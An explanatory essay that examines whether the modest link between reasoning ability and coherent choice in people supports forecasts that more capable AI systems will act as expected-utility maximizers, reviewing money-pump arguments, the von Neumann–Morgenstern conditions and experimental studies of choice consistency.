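# What the link between human ability and coherent choice implies for increasingly capable AI

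## What the inference from people to machines claims

In decision theory, an agent's choices are coherent to the degree that they fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. People who score higher on tests of reasoning tend to make somewhat more coherent choices. Several writers on artificial intelligence similarly expect AI systems to come closer to expected-utility maximization as they become more capable. This means choosing as if each outcome had a fixed number, its utility, and always taking the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The question is whether the modest pattern among people gives any reason to believe the forecast about machines.

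An incoherent chooser can lose money. In an example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), someone has a preference cycle, in which she prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose she will pay a penny for any swap that gets her a fruit she likes better. She starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. She has an apple again and is three pennies poorer. Her preferences haven't changed, so she should agree to repeat the trades, and a hundred rounds cost her £3.

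Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a version in which only the last trade costs anything, which is enough to leave the person with cyclic preferences worse off. In a proper money-pump argument, as Gustafsson defines it, the victim knows in advance what decision problem she faces and still pays for something she could have kept for free, so a person who falls for a trick does not qualify.

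It is unclear how often money pumps occur outside thought experiments. A pump needs a trader who keeps making the right offers, and most people would presumably become suspicious by the second round of trades. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people, or that they fail to learn when it does.

### From no cycles to fixed goals

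"Coherent" has several meanings, some stronger than others, and much confusion comes from testing for a weak one and then drawing conclusions about a strong one.

The weakest requirement is that preferences contain no cycles. Transitivity is slightly stronger: if someone likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. Someone can avoid cycles and still violate transitivity. Suppose each cup of coffee in a long row has one more grain of sugar than the last. A coffee drinker who can't tell each cup from the next is indifferent between them, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the hundredth, in which case her indifference is not transitive. An agent that violates transitivity has no utility function in the ordinary sense, which is why *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) uses transitivity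 as its standard for judging AI-generated answers.

The next requirement is that some utility function should fit all of a person's choices. To test this, economists give a participant money and a list of prices, let her buy what she likes, and repeat this many times with different prices. If she picks one basket when she could have afforded another, they take this to reveal that she prefers the basket she picked. Choi, Kariv and colleagues, in *Who is More Rational?*, use the requirement as a criterion for the quality of decisions. On their view, if someone decides well, her choices maximize some utility function. The test assumes that she prefers more to less, because otherwise a utility function that rated every basket the same would fit any choices she made.

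People rarely pass perfectly, so economists measure how badly they fail, usually with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), a score from 0 to 1 on which 1 is a perfect fit. Suppose a shopper has 12 coins to spend on each of two days. On the first day apples cost 1 coin and pears cost 2, and she buys 2 apples and 5 pears. On the second day the prices are swapped, and she buys 5 apples and 2 pears. Each day she spent all 12 coins when she could have bought the other day's basket for 9, so she has revealed a preference for each basket over the other.

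To compute the index, the economist shrinks both budgets in the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. With any budget above 9 coins, the shopper can still afford the rejected basket with money to spare, so the contradiction remains. It disappears at 9 coins, which gives her a score of 9/12, or 0.75. This is usually taken to mean that she has wasted up to a quarter of her money.

That reading is open to dispute. Echenique's *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) shows that one agent can have less stable preferences than another and still score as more rational on the index. The score also depends on which budgets the experimenter offers. A shopper who faces only one budget scores 1 whatever she buys, because she makes no other choice that could contradict it.

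Expected-utility maximization demands more again, because it covers choices between gambles. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gives the standard account. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility replaces the pounds with numbers for how much the agent cares about each outcome. For an act *a*, it is

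EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(sₐ),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in a state, and U(sₐ) is the utility of what happens if she does *a* in that state. If £4 is someone's bus fare home, she might put the win at +6 and the loss at −8. The bet then has an expected utility of −1, and she is right to turn it down.

A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s connects this formula to the pattern of a person's preferences. As *there are no coherence theorems* summarizes it, an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. One is transitivity. Another is continuity, which requires, roughly, that a small enough risk of the worst outcome not put an agent off a gamble on the best one. The other two matter more for the comparison between people and machines.

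Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two options. A graduate violates it if she cannot rank a career in law against a career in music, and still cannot when the law firm adds £100 to its offer. If she were indifferent between the two careers, the extra £100 would make her prefer law. Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear should also prefer an even chance of an apple or a quince to an even chance of a pear or a quince.

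A person can easily pass the budget test and fail this one. For example, an extremely cautious person might judge every gamble by its worst possible prize, and like apples best and quinces least. She can rank any two gambles, and her preferences have no cycles, so the fruit pump doesn't work on her. If an experimenter asks her to divide money between two accounts and then tosses a coin to decide which one pays out, she will put the same amount in each at any prices and earn a perfect CCEI of 1. But the two fruit gambles both have a quince as their worst prize, so she is indifferent between them. This violates independence, so she is not an expected-utility maximizer even though her choices are entirely consistent.

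The most demanding requirement is that the goals stay fixed. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) conditions apply to preferences at a single time and don't require them to stay the same over time. Yet many people who worry about AI systems as expected-utility maximizers have a permanent goal in mind. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, defines its subject as an entity with a fixed utility function that it maximizes "Stably. Forever.", barring interference with its hardware. AI Impacts gives a contrasting example of a company that goes through three chief executives in turn, each with different views about everything. Each may run the firm with perfect consistency while in charge, but the company still wastes a great deal of effort pushing into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its core business the next.

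All of these requirements constrain behaviour only if what counts as an outcome is settled first. As AI Impacts also points out, any history of behaviour maximizes some utility function, namely one that rates that history above every other. The woman with the fruit could count as coherent if she cared about the whole sequence of swaps for its own sake. Experimenters rule this out by fixing the outcomes in advance as money or goods, and the forecast about machines needs a similar restriction to predict anything.

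### What ability tests and correlations measure

Cognitive ability here means a person's performance on reasoning tests relative to other people. Sofianos, an economist at Durham University, says two tests predominate in his field. Raven's matrices show a grid of abstract patterns with one piece missing, and the participant picks the piece that completes it. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. Other researchers use whatever scores are available. The 30 articles in the meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* include studies that used American college-entrance scores, school grades and numeracy tests. As a result, "abler people" refers to slightly different people in different studies.

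These tests all rank people relative to one another. A high Raven score puts someone near the top of a population, but it does not give an amount of intelligence the way a thermometer gives a temperature. This causes no trouble when discussing only people, but an AI system's capability is its performance on benchmarks, and no conversion between the two scales exists.

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two such measurements move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. If the correlation were 0.2, to pick a number for illustration, differences in ability would account for 4% of the variation in coherence, since 0.2 squared is 0.04. If both measurements follow a bell curve and one picks two people at random, the person with the higher ability score would also be the more coherent one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A relation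 of this size can be real and visible in a large sample, yet nearly useless for predicting what any one person will do.

The correlation also doesn't establish a cause. Someone who reads instructions carefully or slept well will do better on both a matrix test and a budget experiment. The correlation describes differences between people, each of whom grew up with roughly the ability they have. It doesn't show what would happen to a single mind if its ability rose a long way, which is the question of interest for machines.

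### The five premises

Getting from the human correlation to the machine forecast takes five premises.

1. People with greater cognitive ability choose more coherently.
2. Ability reduces incoherence of every kind, and not only random error.
3. The incoherence that ability reduces includes incoherence of goals.
4. The relation between ability and coherence continues beyond the human range.
5. Machines gain capability in a way that brings the same effect.

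The conclusion is that sufficiently capable machines will approach expected-utility maximization.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and psychologists and economists have data on it. The main complication is that a study that counts preference cycles or computes a CCEI tests the weaker requirements of coherence, while the conclusion concerns a much stronger one.

The inference needs Premise 2 because people are inconsistent for different reasons. A shopper who misreads a price tag makes a random error, and she would probably choose correctly if offered the same choice again. A man who buys a gym membership every January and cancels it every March has conflicting motives, and reading the price more carefully would not change what he does. If greater ability mainly reduces random errors, coherence will rise with ability even though conflicting motives remain. Extending that trend to superhuman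 ability would give an agent that makes no random errors but still has conflicting motives.

Premise 3 follows from premise 2, since incoherence of goals is one kind of incoherence, but it is listed separately because the conclusion depends heavily on it. An investor who wants as much money as possible but miscalculates compound interest has a goal that better arithmetic will serve. A person with no single ranking of outcomes has no such goal for arithmetic to serve. An expected-utility maximizer needs both a ranking and the skill to act on it, and tests of human reasoning mostly measure skill.

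Everything so far concerns only people. Premise 4 extends the relation beyond the human population, to levels of ability at which nobody has measured it. Such extrapolation sometimes works and sometimes fails badly, and a correlation coefficient doesn't show where a linear relation stops holding. Premise 5 then applies the relation to machines, but brains and language models acquire their abilities by different processes. If coherence in people comes from something that accompanies ability, such as schooling or years of living with the consequences of their own mistakes, a machine could gain the ability without the coherence.

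The stronger reading of the conclusion is that a capable machine contains an explicit utility function and computes with it. The weaker reading is that an observer can model the machine as if it did, whatever goes on inside. Bales uses the weaker reading on the grounds that it is enough for prediction. It is also the fairer one to assess here, because budget experiments don't show how people make their choices.

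A defender also does not have to hold all five premises without exception. She could claim only that the human pattern makes coherent machines somewhat more likely. Each premise then holds to a degree, and the doubts about each one compound to weaken support for the conclusion. If the correlation in people is weak, and it is unclear what it measures and how far it extends, very little support could remain.

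### The argument that needs no human data

Most people who expect capable AI to be coherent relied on a different argument. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from what an agent loses by being incoherent. In Omohundro's example, which Arbital's *Coherence theorems* reproduces, someone prefers being in San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so spends a lot of money on taxis. Yudkowsky developed the idea in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

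Bales sets out the reasoning in two steps. First, any agent that violates the conditions for expected utility is vulnerable to a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Second, sophisticated AI systems will not be vulnerable to such trades, because being exploitable interferes with acting competently and developers will work hard to make their systems competent. Such systems will therefore meet the conditions and behave as if they maximized expected utility.

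The second step can happen in more than one way. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an agent with shifting drives might notice that it is paying for taxi rides that take it in a circle and modify itself, or its programmers might notice and fix it because they don't want to waste the money either. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* contains another version of the argument. If humans could spot an exploitable inconsistency in a much smarter agent, the agent could have spotted it too, so it should look coherent to humans. Shah disputes the further step from coherence to goal-directed behaviour, arguing that coherence rules out no behaviour at all.

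The exploitation argument does not draw on experiments on people. If psychologists found that ability and coherence were unrelated in humans, an advocate of the argument could reply that people are not under enough pressure, or cannot rewrite themselves. Likewise, the correlation between ability and coherence in humans could hold even if the argument is weak or wrong. Bales thinks its simple form fails, and Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page, thinks it establishes a pressure towards coherence of unknown and possibly negligible strength.

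If clever agents notice that they are losing money and change their choices to stop it, clever people should show fewer preference cycles than others, at least where cycles leave them worse off. Human data can therefore serve as a rough check on that mechanism. But someone who believes in the human correlation only because she expects clever people to notice their losses should not count it as a separate reason for the forecast. And if Arkes and colleagues are right that incoherence seldom does people much harm, the check is weak, because people have had little reason to change their choices.

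### Who appeals to the human evidence

Unlike the exploitation argument, which has a literature, the inference from people appears mainly in passing remarks, and nobody seems to have published a full defence of it yet.

One such remark appears under the LessWrong post on VNM-agents. A commenter listing related reading recalled a paper showing that more intelligent humans have less cyclic preferences, but could not find it after half an hour of searching. The commenter tagged the recollection "85%", presumably to indicate confidence in it. A later edit identified the paper as "Rustichini 2015". The remark is weak support for a forecast about machines. It would bear on premise 1 if the recollection is accurate, and the commenter did not claim more than that.

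*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* asks whether people would inevitably behave more like expected-utility maximizers if they got smarter and thought for longer, or whether they happened upon a simple piece of mathematics and took it as a model for how to behave. People sometimes calculate expected utilities, seek power and protect their goals from change. They also follow friendships, traditions and whims, and perhaps did so more in the past. The post leaves the question open, but tentatively suggests that a mind could adopt any of several such models for a time, and that a mind which believes in one gets better at following it.

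That guess matters for the five premises because it offers another explanation of the human correlation. Clever people are more likely to have taken a course in economics or decision theory. If some of them choose consistently because they learned that rational people do, their coherence comes partly from what universities teach. A machine might learn the same habit from the same textbooks, or it might equally learn a different one from the rest of its training data.

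The commenter's reading list also includes an opposing essay on the "hot mess theory of AI misalignment", whose thesis is that more intelligent agents behave *less* coherently. The commenter has some gripes about the essay's methods, which rest on a small survey of researchers' judgements. The machine-learning researcher who proposed the theory does not accept the inference's starting point, because he thinks it is unclear whether smarter people are more self-consistent than others.

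## How closely ability and coherence go together in people

Several experiments have measured reasoning ability and coherence in the same people, and most find that people who reason better are slightly more coherent, with correlations between about 0.1 and 0.2. The strength of the link depends on the test of coherence, and the link may disappear outside the laboratory.

### Budget choices in Dutch households

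Choi and colleagues ran the budget test on 1,182 adults from an online panel representative of Dutch-speaking households. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pick one account at random and count only the points in it. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one choice to the next. At the end, each person received €0.25 a point for one randomly chosen round.

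The average score on the efficiency index (CCEI) was 0.881, which is usually read to mean that people wasted up to 12% of their money by choosing inconsistently. People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than people with high incomes, people with little education scored 2.6 points lower than people with a lot, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than young people.

Schooling and income go together with test scores, but they also reflect family background and much else, so none of these is a gap in ability. The economists had ability scores for some participants, from two tests the panel had given. They dropped one, a short version of Raven's matrices, because the scores hardly varied. The other was the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions. Among the 467 people who took both the reflection test and the budget experiment, the correlation between the two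 scores was 0.193.

A correlation of 0.193 means that ability accounts for only about 4% of the differences in coherence. The study's figures imply that the standard deviation of the index was about 0.13. Someone one standard deviation above average on the reflection test should therefore score about 0.193 × 0.13 = 0.025 higher on the index, which means wasting up to 2.5 percentage points less of her budget. This is about the same as the gap between the more and less educated, and half the gap between young and old.

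Choi and colleagues also found that a household had 15–19% more wealth for each standard deviation by which the person in charge of its finances scored higher on the coherence index. This is some evidence against the view of Arkes and his co-authors that incoherence does people little harm, although the wealth gap could have other causes. Controlling for reflection test scores weakened the association somewhat but did not remove it, so the budget task seems to measure something besides ability.

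### Switching back and forth on a price list

Other studies use a quicker test, which economists call a multiple price list. The participant sees a column of choices between a gamble and a sure payment. In an example from *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, the gamble is an even chance of $300 or nothing on all 20 rows, while the sure payment rises down the list from $0 to $190. A coherent person takes the gamble until the sure payment is large enough, then takes the sure payment on every later row. Suppose someone takes $60 over the gamble, but takes the gamble over $70. She presumably prefers $70 to $60, so her preferences form a cycle.

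The same meta-analysis reports results from Hefti and colleagues, who gave a price list to 672 students at two universities in Zurich. Of these students, 38 (about 5.7%) switched more than once. Higher-ability students were less likely to do so, with a correlation of −0.21 between multiple switching and the number of Raven's matrices solved.

A small correlation can hide a large difference when the behaviour is rare. If the researchers recorded only whether each student switched more than once, −0.21 implies that the 38 multiple switchers scored about 0.9 standard deviations below the other students on Raven's test. The list detected no inconsistency in the other 634 students, so it cannot show whether ability made any difference among them.

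Burks and colleagues (2009) found a similar link outside universities, among 1,000 trainee truck drivers. Choi and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.22 between IQ and switching no more than once on lists of choices about risk and waiting for money. According to *Individual differences in competent consumer choice*, the ability tests covered numeracy, planning and non-verbal IQ, and abler trainees were more likely to finish the course when dropping out meant repaying its cost.

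*Measures of cognitive ability and choice inconsistency* (Willadsen, Zaccagni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies, with 686 children and 2,332 adults. Scores on both Raven's matrices and the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted who would choose inconsistently. The adults did a task about risk, and the children did tasks about risk and about waiting for a reward. The finding makes it unlikely that the link exists only among students. The link could still be weak, though, because in a sample of 2,332 people even a correlation of about 0.04 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

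Willadsen and colleagues also found that the two ability tests correlated at only 0.3. Studies that use one test therefore measure a somewhat different ability from studies that use the other, so it is a little surprising that their results agree as well as they do.

### How much practice changes

Price lists and budget choices test only whether some ranking fits a person's choices. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, also tested expected-utility maximization. They showed 308 people in university laboratories in Scotland and Germany each of 15 menus of lotteries five times. Each menu offered two, three or four lotteries with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. Participants could put off a choice but risked paying a small fee later, and they got no feedback on the lotteries' outcomes.

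In the first round of 15 choices, 34% of participants made choices that fitted some strict ranking of the lotteries, which economists call maximizing ordinal utility. Only 24% also passed the extra tests for expected utility. By the fifth round, these shares had risen to 57.5% and 40%, and the average time per choice had fallen from 21 seconds to 8. Participants' reasoning ability can't have changed much in one sitting, so people evidently can become much more coherent just by getting used to a task.

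The link with ability was weaker than in the other studies. After making their choices, participants took a 16-question reasoning test. Dohmen and Gerasimou counted how many of each person's choices failed to fit a ranking, and this number correlated at −0.12 with test scores. The correlation was −0.17 for the four verbal questions but only −0.04 for the four matrix questions, which resemble Raven's test. Four questions make a crude test, so the matrix result is weak evidence against the result from Zurich.

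The people who learned were also slightly more able than those who didn't. The 78 participants who failed to fit a ranking at first but did so by the last round got 63% of the reasoning questions right on average, while the 117 who never did got 58%, a difference of less than one question out of 16. For expected utility, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The economists call this part of their analysis exploratory, which seems right, since they compared the groups on eight versions of the ability score and a few such comparisons could come out significant by luck.

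The link between ability and coherence also depended on which condition of rationality was tested. One way to be inconsistent is to choose lottery A over B and later choose B over A. For each additional verbal question a participant answered correctly, the chance of such a reversal was about 13 percentage points lower. But none of the four parts of the ability test significantly predicted whether a participant violated independence or put off a choice, which is a possible sign of incomplete preferences.

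This weakens any argument from the human data to expected-utility maximization, because an agent needs completeness and independence as well as a consistent ranking. Practice did little to improve them either. The share of people violating independence fell only from 32% to 25%, and the share who put off at least one choice stayed at 15 or 16% in every round. Both tests are weak, however. Only one pair of menus could reveal a violation of independence, and some people may have put off a choice because the probabilities looked tedious.

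Many participants changed their minds between rounds, but Dohmen and Gerasimou found nobody with a stable preference cycle, meaning someone who chose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time those choices came up. If stable cycles are this rare, there are few of them for greater ability to remove.

### From the laboratory to the supermarket

If coherence is a single trait, people who are coherent in one setting should tend to be coherent in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this on customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They used two years of meat and vegetable purchases to compute an efficiency index for each shopper from the prices she faced and the amounts she bought each month. They then had 1,055 of these shoppers do a budget experiment much like the Dutch one, with 22 choices.

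The average scores were almost the same, 0.946 in the shop and 0.941 in the experiment. But the correlation between shoppers' scores in the two settings was close to zero, both with the CCEI and with three other indices of consistency.

Coherence did carry over from one experimental task to another. A further 302 shoppers divided money between risky accounts, shared money with a stranger, and split a budget between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their coherence scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. For supermarket purchases, the correlations between different foods or different years ranged only from −0.05 to 0.19.

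Chen and colleagues also gave people seven questions from Raven's matrices. After controlling for education, income and personality, among other things, the Raven's score did not significantly predict the efficiency index in either setting. It did predict the experiment's stricter score, which also falls when people put most of their tokens in the account that pays less per token. Since both accounts were equally likely to pay out, this is a mistake whatever one's attitude to risk. In the shop, more frequent shoppers were more consistent.

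An economic experiment may be partly a test of reasoning. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, point out that tests of rationality usually set people unfamiliar problems, and fluid intelligence is the ability to solve such problems. Dividing tokens between two accounts at changing exchange rates is new to almost everyone, whereas people buying vegetables can draw on experience, which may help them more than cleverness does.

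The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West had already found, in seven studies reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), that many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. Some of these, such as neglecting base rates, are mistakes about what is likely, and people can make them while having coherent preferences. Others, such as framing effects, make preferences incoherent. A patient who would accept an operation with a 90% survival rate but refuse one with a 10% death rate ranks the same outcomes in two different ways.

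Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009) also lists certainty effects, a bias that violates independence. For example, someone might prefer a sure £30 to an 80% chance of £45, but prefer a 20% chance of £45 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair is the first with the chances of winning divided by four, so an expected-utility maximizer who takes the sure £30 would also take the 25% chance of £30. Stanovich and West's finding that ability makes no difference to this pattern fits the lack of a link between ability and independence in Dohmen and Gerasimou's data.

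The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports, however, that several of these biases, including framing effects, are independent of intelligence in experiments where each participant sees only one version of the problem. Half hear the survival rate and half hear the death rate, so nobody has a chance to notice the inconsistency and correct it. A clever person might well do so if she saw the two versions side by side. Many of the participants were also university students, who differ less in ability than the general public, which makes correlations smaller. Even Stanovich and West found, in a further experiment, that higher ability did go with avoiding some biases.

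### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Someone who believes premise 1 could reply that all these correlations understate the link between ability and coherence, because the tests are noisy. A person might score 0.95 on 25 budget choices one day and 0.85 the next. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between people. If the reliability is 0.8, the other 20% of the variation is chance. Researchers can estimate reliability by giving the same people two equivalent versions of the test and correlating their scores.

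Chance variation spreads the scores out without making the two tests agree any better, so it pulls their correlation towards zero. If the chance variation in one test is unrelated to everything else, including the chance variation in the other test, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second).

Suppose the ability test has a reliability of 0.8 and the coherence test has a reliability of 0.5. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.2 by the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, which is about 0.63, gives a true correlation of about 0.32. Ability would then account for 10% of the variation in underlying coherence instead of 4%. In a random pair of people, the abler one would be the more coherent about 60% of the time, up from 56%.

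The figure of 0.5 is a guess, but it has some support. Chen and colleagues calculate from an earlier experiment that people's consistency in choices about risk correlated at 0.51 with their consistency in choices about waiting. Because those are different tasks, each task's own reliability may well be higher, which would make the correction smaller.

Other evidence suggests a larger correction. In a separate experiment, von Gaudecker and colleagues had estimated how often 624 of the Dutch participants chose at random. Among these people, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.178 between the CCEI and a low rate of random choice. If the coherence test had a reliability of 0.178, an observed correlation of 0.2 would imply a true one of about 0.53.

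But the formula treats all disagreement between tests as chance, so it assumes that the two experiments measured the same thing. If they measured different skills, dividing by such a low reliability makes ability look strongly linked to a general coherence that does not exist.

In the supermarket study, shoppers' consistency over one two-year period correlated with their consistency over another at only 0.11 to 0.19, so the shop scores are very noisy. If their reliability is 0.15 and the experiment's is 0.41, even a perfect underlying correlation between the two settings would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.25. A correlation of that size would still be obvious in a sample of 1,055, but the one Chen and colleagues found was not significant even at the 10% level. That means it was below about 0.05, or below about 0.2 after correcting for noise. Sampling error could raise this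 somewhat, but coherence in the experiment and coherence in the shop still seem to have little in common.

The correction therefore supports premise 1 only in part. The true correlation between ability and coherence on a given laboratory task is plausibly nearer 0.3 than 0.2, but this does not make coherence on that task a guide to behavior elsewhere. The correction also does not help with independence and completeness, because Dohmen and Gerasimou found no significant link between ability and either of them.

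### Attention, comprehension and education

Correcting for noise can also make a spurious link look stronger. Dohmen and Gerasimou gave their reasoning test straight after the 75 choices. Someone who was tired or bored that day would probably have done badly at both. The formula assumes this doesn't happen, so it would magnify that part of the correlation along with the rest.

Comprehension is probably a bigger worry, especially for the price lists. According to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, multiple switching indicates that people have not understood the logic of the procedure. A student who misreads the list may have coherent preferences about money but be answering a different question. Dohmen and Gerasimou required participants to pass a quiz on the instructions before starting, which might be one reason they found a weaker link. Even in their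 experiment, the verbal questions predicted coherence best, so some of the link could still come from how easily people followed what they read.

Education might raise both ability and consistency scores. Among Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants, students of mathematics and computer science were about 22 percentage points more likely than humanities students to make choices that fit a ranking in a given round, even after controlling for ability scores. Those courses may teach people to choose consistently, or they may attract people who already do. But Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of education on consistency in either the shop or the experiment.

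All of this is consistent with Premise 1, which is only that people with higher ability choose more coherently, not that their ability is the reason. The later steps of the inference require more than this correlation. If people with higher ability do better mainly because they understand unfamiliar instructions, the trend is no evidence for those steps.

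## Random error and conflicting motives

The simplest explanation of the link between ability and coherence is that more capable people make fewer slips. Premise 2 requires that ability also reduce the incoherence caused by conflicting motives. There is good evidence that more capable people make fewer slips, but much less evidence that their motives conflict less.

### The trembling hand

Economists often model slips as a trembling hand. A person has a fixed ranking of the options and usually follows it, but on each choice there is a constant probability that her hand trembles and she picks at random. With two options, half of these random picks are of the one she prefers anyway, so someone who trembles on 40% of her choices goes against her ranking on 20% of them.

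Random errors can push a score in one direction instead of cancelling out across many choices. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Tyran and colleagues (2013) explain why with two women, Ann and Beth, who have the same attitude to risk. Ann never makes an error, but Beth sometimes chooses at random. Each gets a list of ten choices between a fairly safe lottery and a riskier one that improves down the list, and the experimenter measures caution by counting the safe choices.

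Suppose the risky lottery becomes attractive early in a list, so that both Ann and Beth would ideally take the safe lottery three times. Ann does so, but Beth trembles on 20% of rows, choosing at random. Someone who chose at random on every row would take the safe lottery five times on average, so Beth averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 safe choices and looks more cautious than Ann. On a late-switch list, where both would ideally take the safe lottery seven times, Beth averages 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 and looks more daring. If abler people tremble less, ability will seem to go with daring on the early-switch list and with caution on the late-switch list, even if it is unrelated to people's actual attitudes to risk.

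Andersson and colleagues invited a random sample of Danish adults to do an early-switch list online, and about a year later invited those who had completed it to do a late-switch list. They measured ability with 20 matrix puzzles. The correlation between ability and safe choices was −0.085 on the early-switch list and +0.129 on the late-switch list. Among the 793 people in the analysis who did both lists, the correlations were −0.121 and +0.096. These correlations are small, but a real link between ability and caution should not change sign with the list.

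The economists then estimated attitudes to risk and the amount of noise together, letting both depend on ability. Ability predicted noise but not attitude to risk. By their estimates, someone who solved 15 of the puzzles had about half as much noise in her choices as someone who solved 5, although the effect shrank by around 40% once they controlled for age, education, sex and personality. The published version, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), keeps the conclusion that ability is related to random choice but not to risk preferences.

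The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* supports this with 62 correlations from 30 studies and more than 18,000 participants. The average correlation between ability and risk aversion was −0.03, with a 95% credible interval from −0.08 to 0.02. Task design mattered much more. Random choices look daring on tasks where the safe option has the higher average payoff in every row, and cautious on tasks where the gamble does. Moving from the first kind of task to the second lowered the correlation by about 0.26.

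The raw averages fit only half of the prediction. In tasks where random choice looks cautious, the average correlation was −0.10, as expected if less able people choose more randomly. But in tasks where random choice looks daring, it was only 0.01, no higher than the 0.02 in balanced tasks. The Danish experiments are better evidence for this second half of the prediction, because the same people did both lists.

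None of this tests premise 2 directly. A risk-averse person can still be coherent, because a cautious person can maximize expected utility. The "noise" in these estimates also includes any variation in choices that a single fitted utility function doesn't explain. If someone chooses out of greed on some rows and fear on others, that conflict is part of the noise, along with random error. More able people could therefore have less conflict between motives as well as make fewer random errors, and these studies can't separate the two.

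### What happens to cycles when errors disappear

The difference matters because removing errors can make an agent either more or less coherent. Suppose Beth ranks a camping holiday above a beach hotel, and the hotel above a city break. A friend offers her the three possible pairs one at a time, and on each she chooses against her ranking with probability *e*, independently of the others.

Her choices can form a cycle in two ways. She might go wrong only on camping against the city break, which has probability *e*(1−*e*)². Or she might get that pair right and go wrong on the other two, which has probability *e*²(1−*e*). The total is

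*e*(1−*e*)² + *e*²(1−*e*) = *e*(1−*e*).

With *e* at 0.2 this is 16%, and with *e* at 0.05 it is 4.75%.

Her friend Carol has three equally strong motives. She wants to save money, which favours camping, then the hotel, then the city break. She wants to rest, which favours the hotel, then the city break, then camping. And she wants to see something new, which favours the city break, then camping, then the hotel. If she compares two options at a time and goes with the one that two of her three motives favour, her preferences form a cycle even though she has made no mistake: she prefers camping to the hotel, the hotel to the city break, and the city break to camping.

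If Carol can also make errors, her choices still form a cycle when she makes none or when she makes three, which reverses the cycle. The probability of a cycle is (1−*e*)³ + *e*³.

| Chance of error on each choice | Chance that Beth's choices form a cycle | Chance that Carol's choices form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 16% | 52% |
| 5% | 4.75% | about 86% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

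When errors are as common as correct choices, the two women's choices are indistinguishable. As errors become rarer, Beth becomes more coherent and Carol becomes more reliably incoherent. If ability only reduced errors, a cleverer Carol would make circular choices more often.

A study of a mixed group could easily miss this. Carol's probability simplifies to 1 − 3*e*(1−*e*), so whenever Beth's chance of a cycle falls by one percentage point, Carol's rises by three. Fewer errors will therefore reduce cycles in the whole group as long as less than a quarter of its members are like Carol. A researcher could correctly find that more able people have fewer cycles on average, even though ability increased cycles in a sizeable minority.

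Such people seem to be rare in practice, at least when the options are lotteries, since Dohmen and Gerasimou found no stable preference cycles. Conflicting motives also don't have to produce incoherent choices. Carol's cycle depends on her choosing by majority vote among her motives, which ignores how strongly each one favours an option. If she instead scored every holiday on each motive and chose the one with the highest total, she would have a single ranking however much her motives conflicted.

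### Planners and doers

Theories of self-control disagree about how a divided mind reaches a decision. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) models a person as an organization with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of her life. Each doer cares only about what she consumes in its own period, while the planner cares about all of them. They conflict because money spent now is not available later.

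Shefrin and Thaler distinguish preferences that change over time from preferences that conflict at a single moment, a distinction they take from Donald McIntosh, a writer on the psychology of rational action. A man has changed his preference if at three in the afternoon he wants fish for dinner and by dinner time he wants meat. A diner has conflicting preferences if she knows she always orders too much when she is hungry and can smell the kitchen. She would order the right amount if she phoned the restaurant at three.

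More intelligence would not obviously help the diner, who may know exactly how much she should eat. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) describes self-control problems as preventing people from carrying out their best plans "even if they can compute them".

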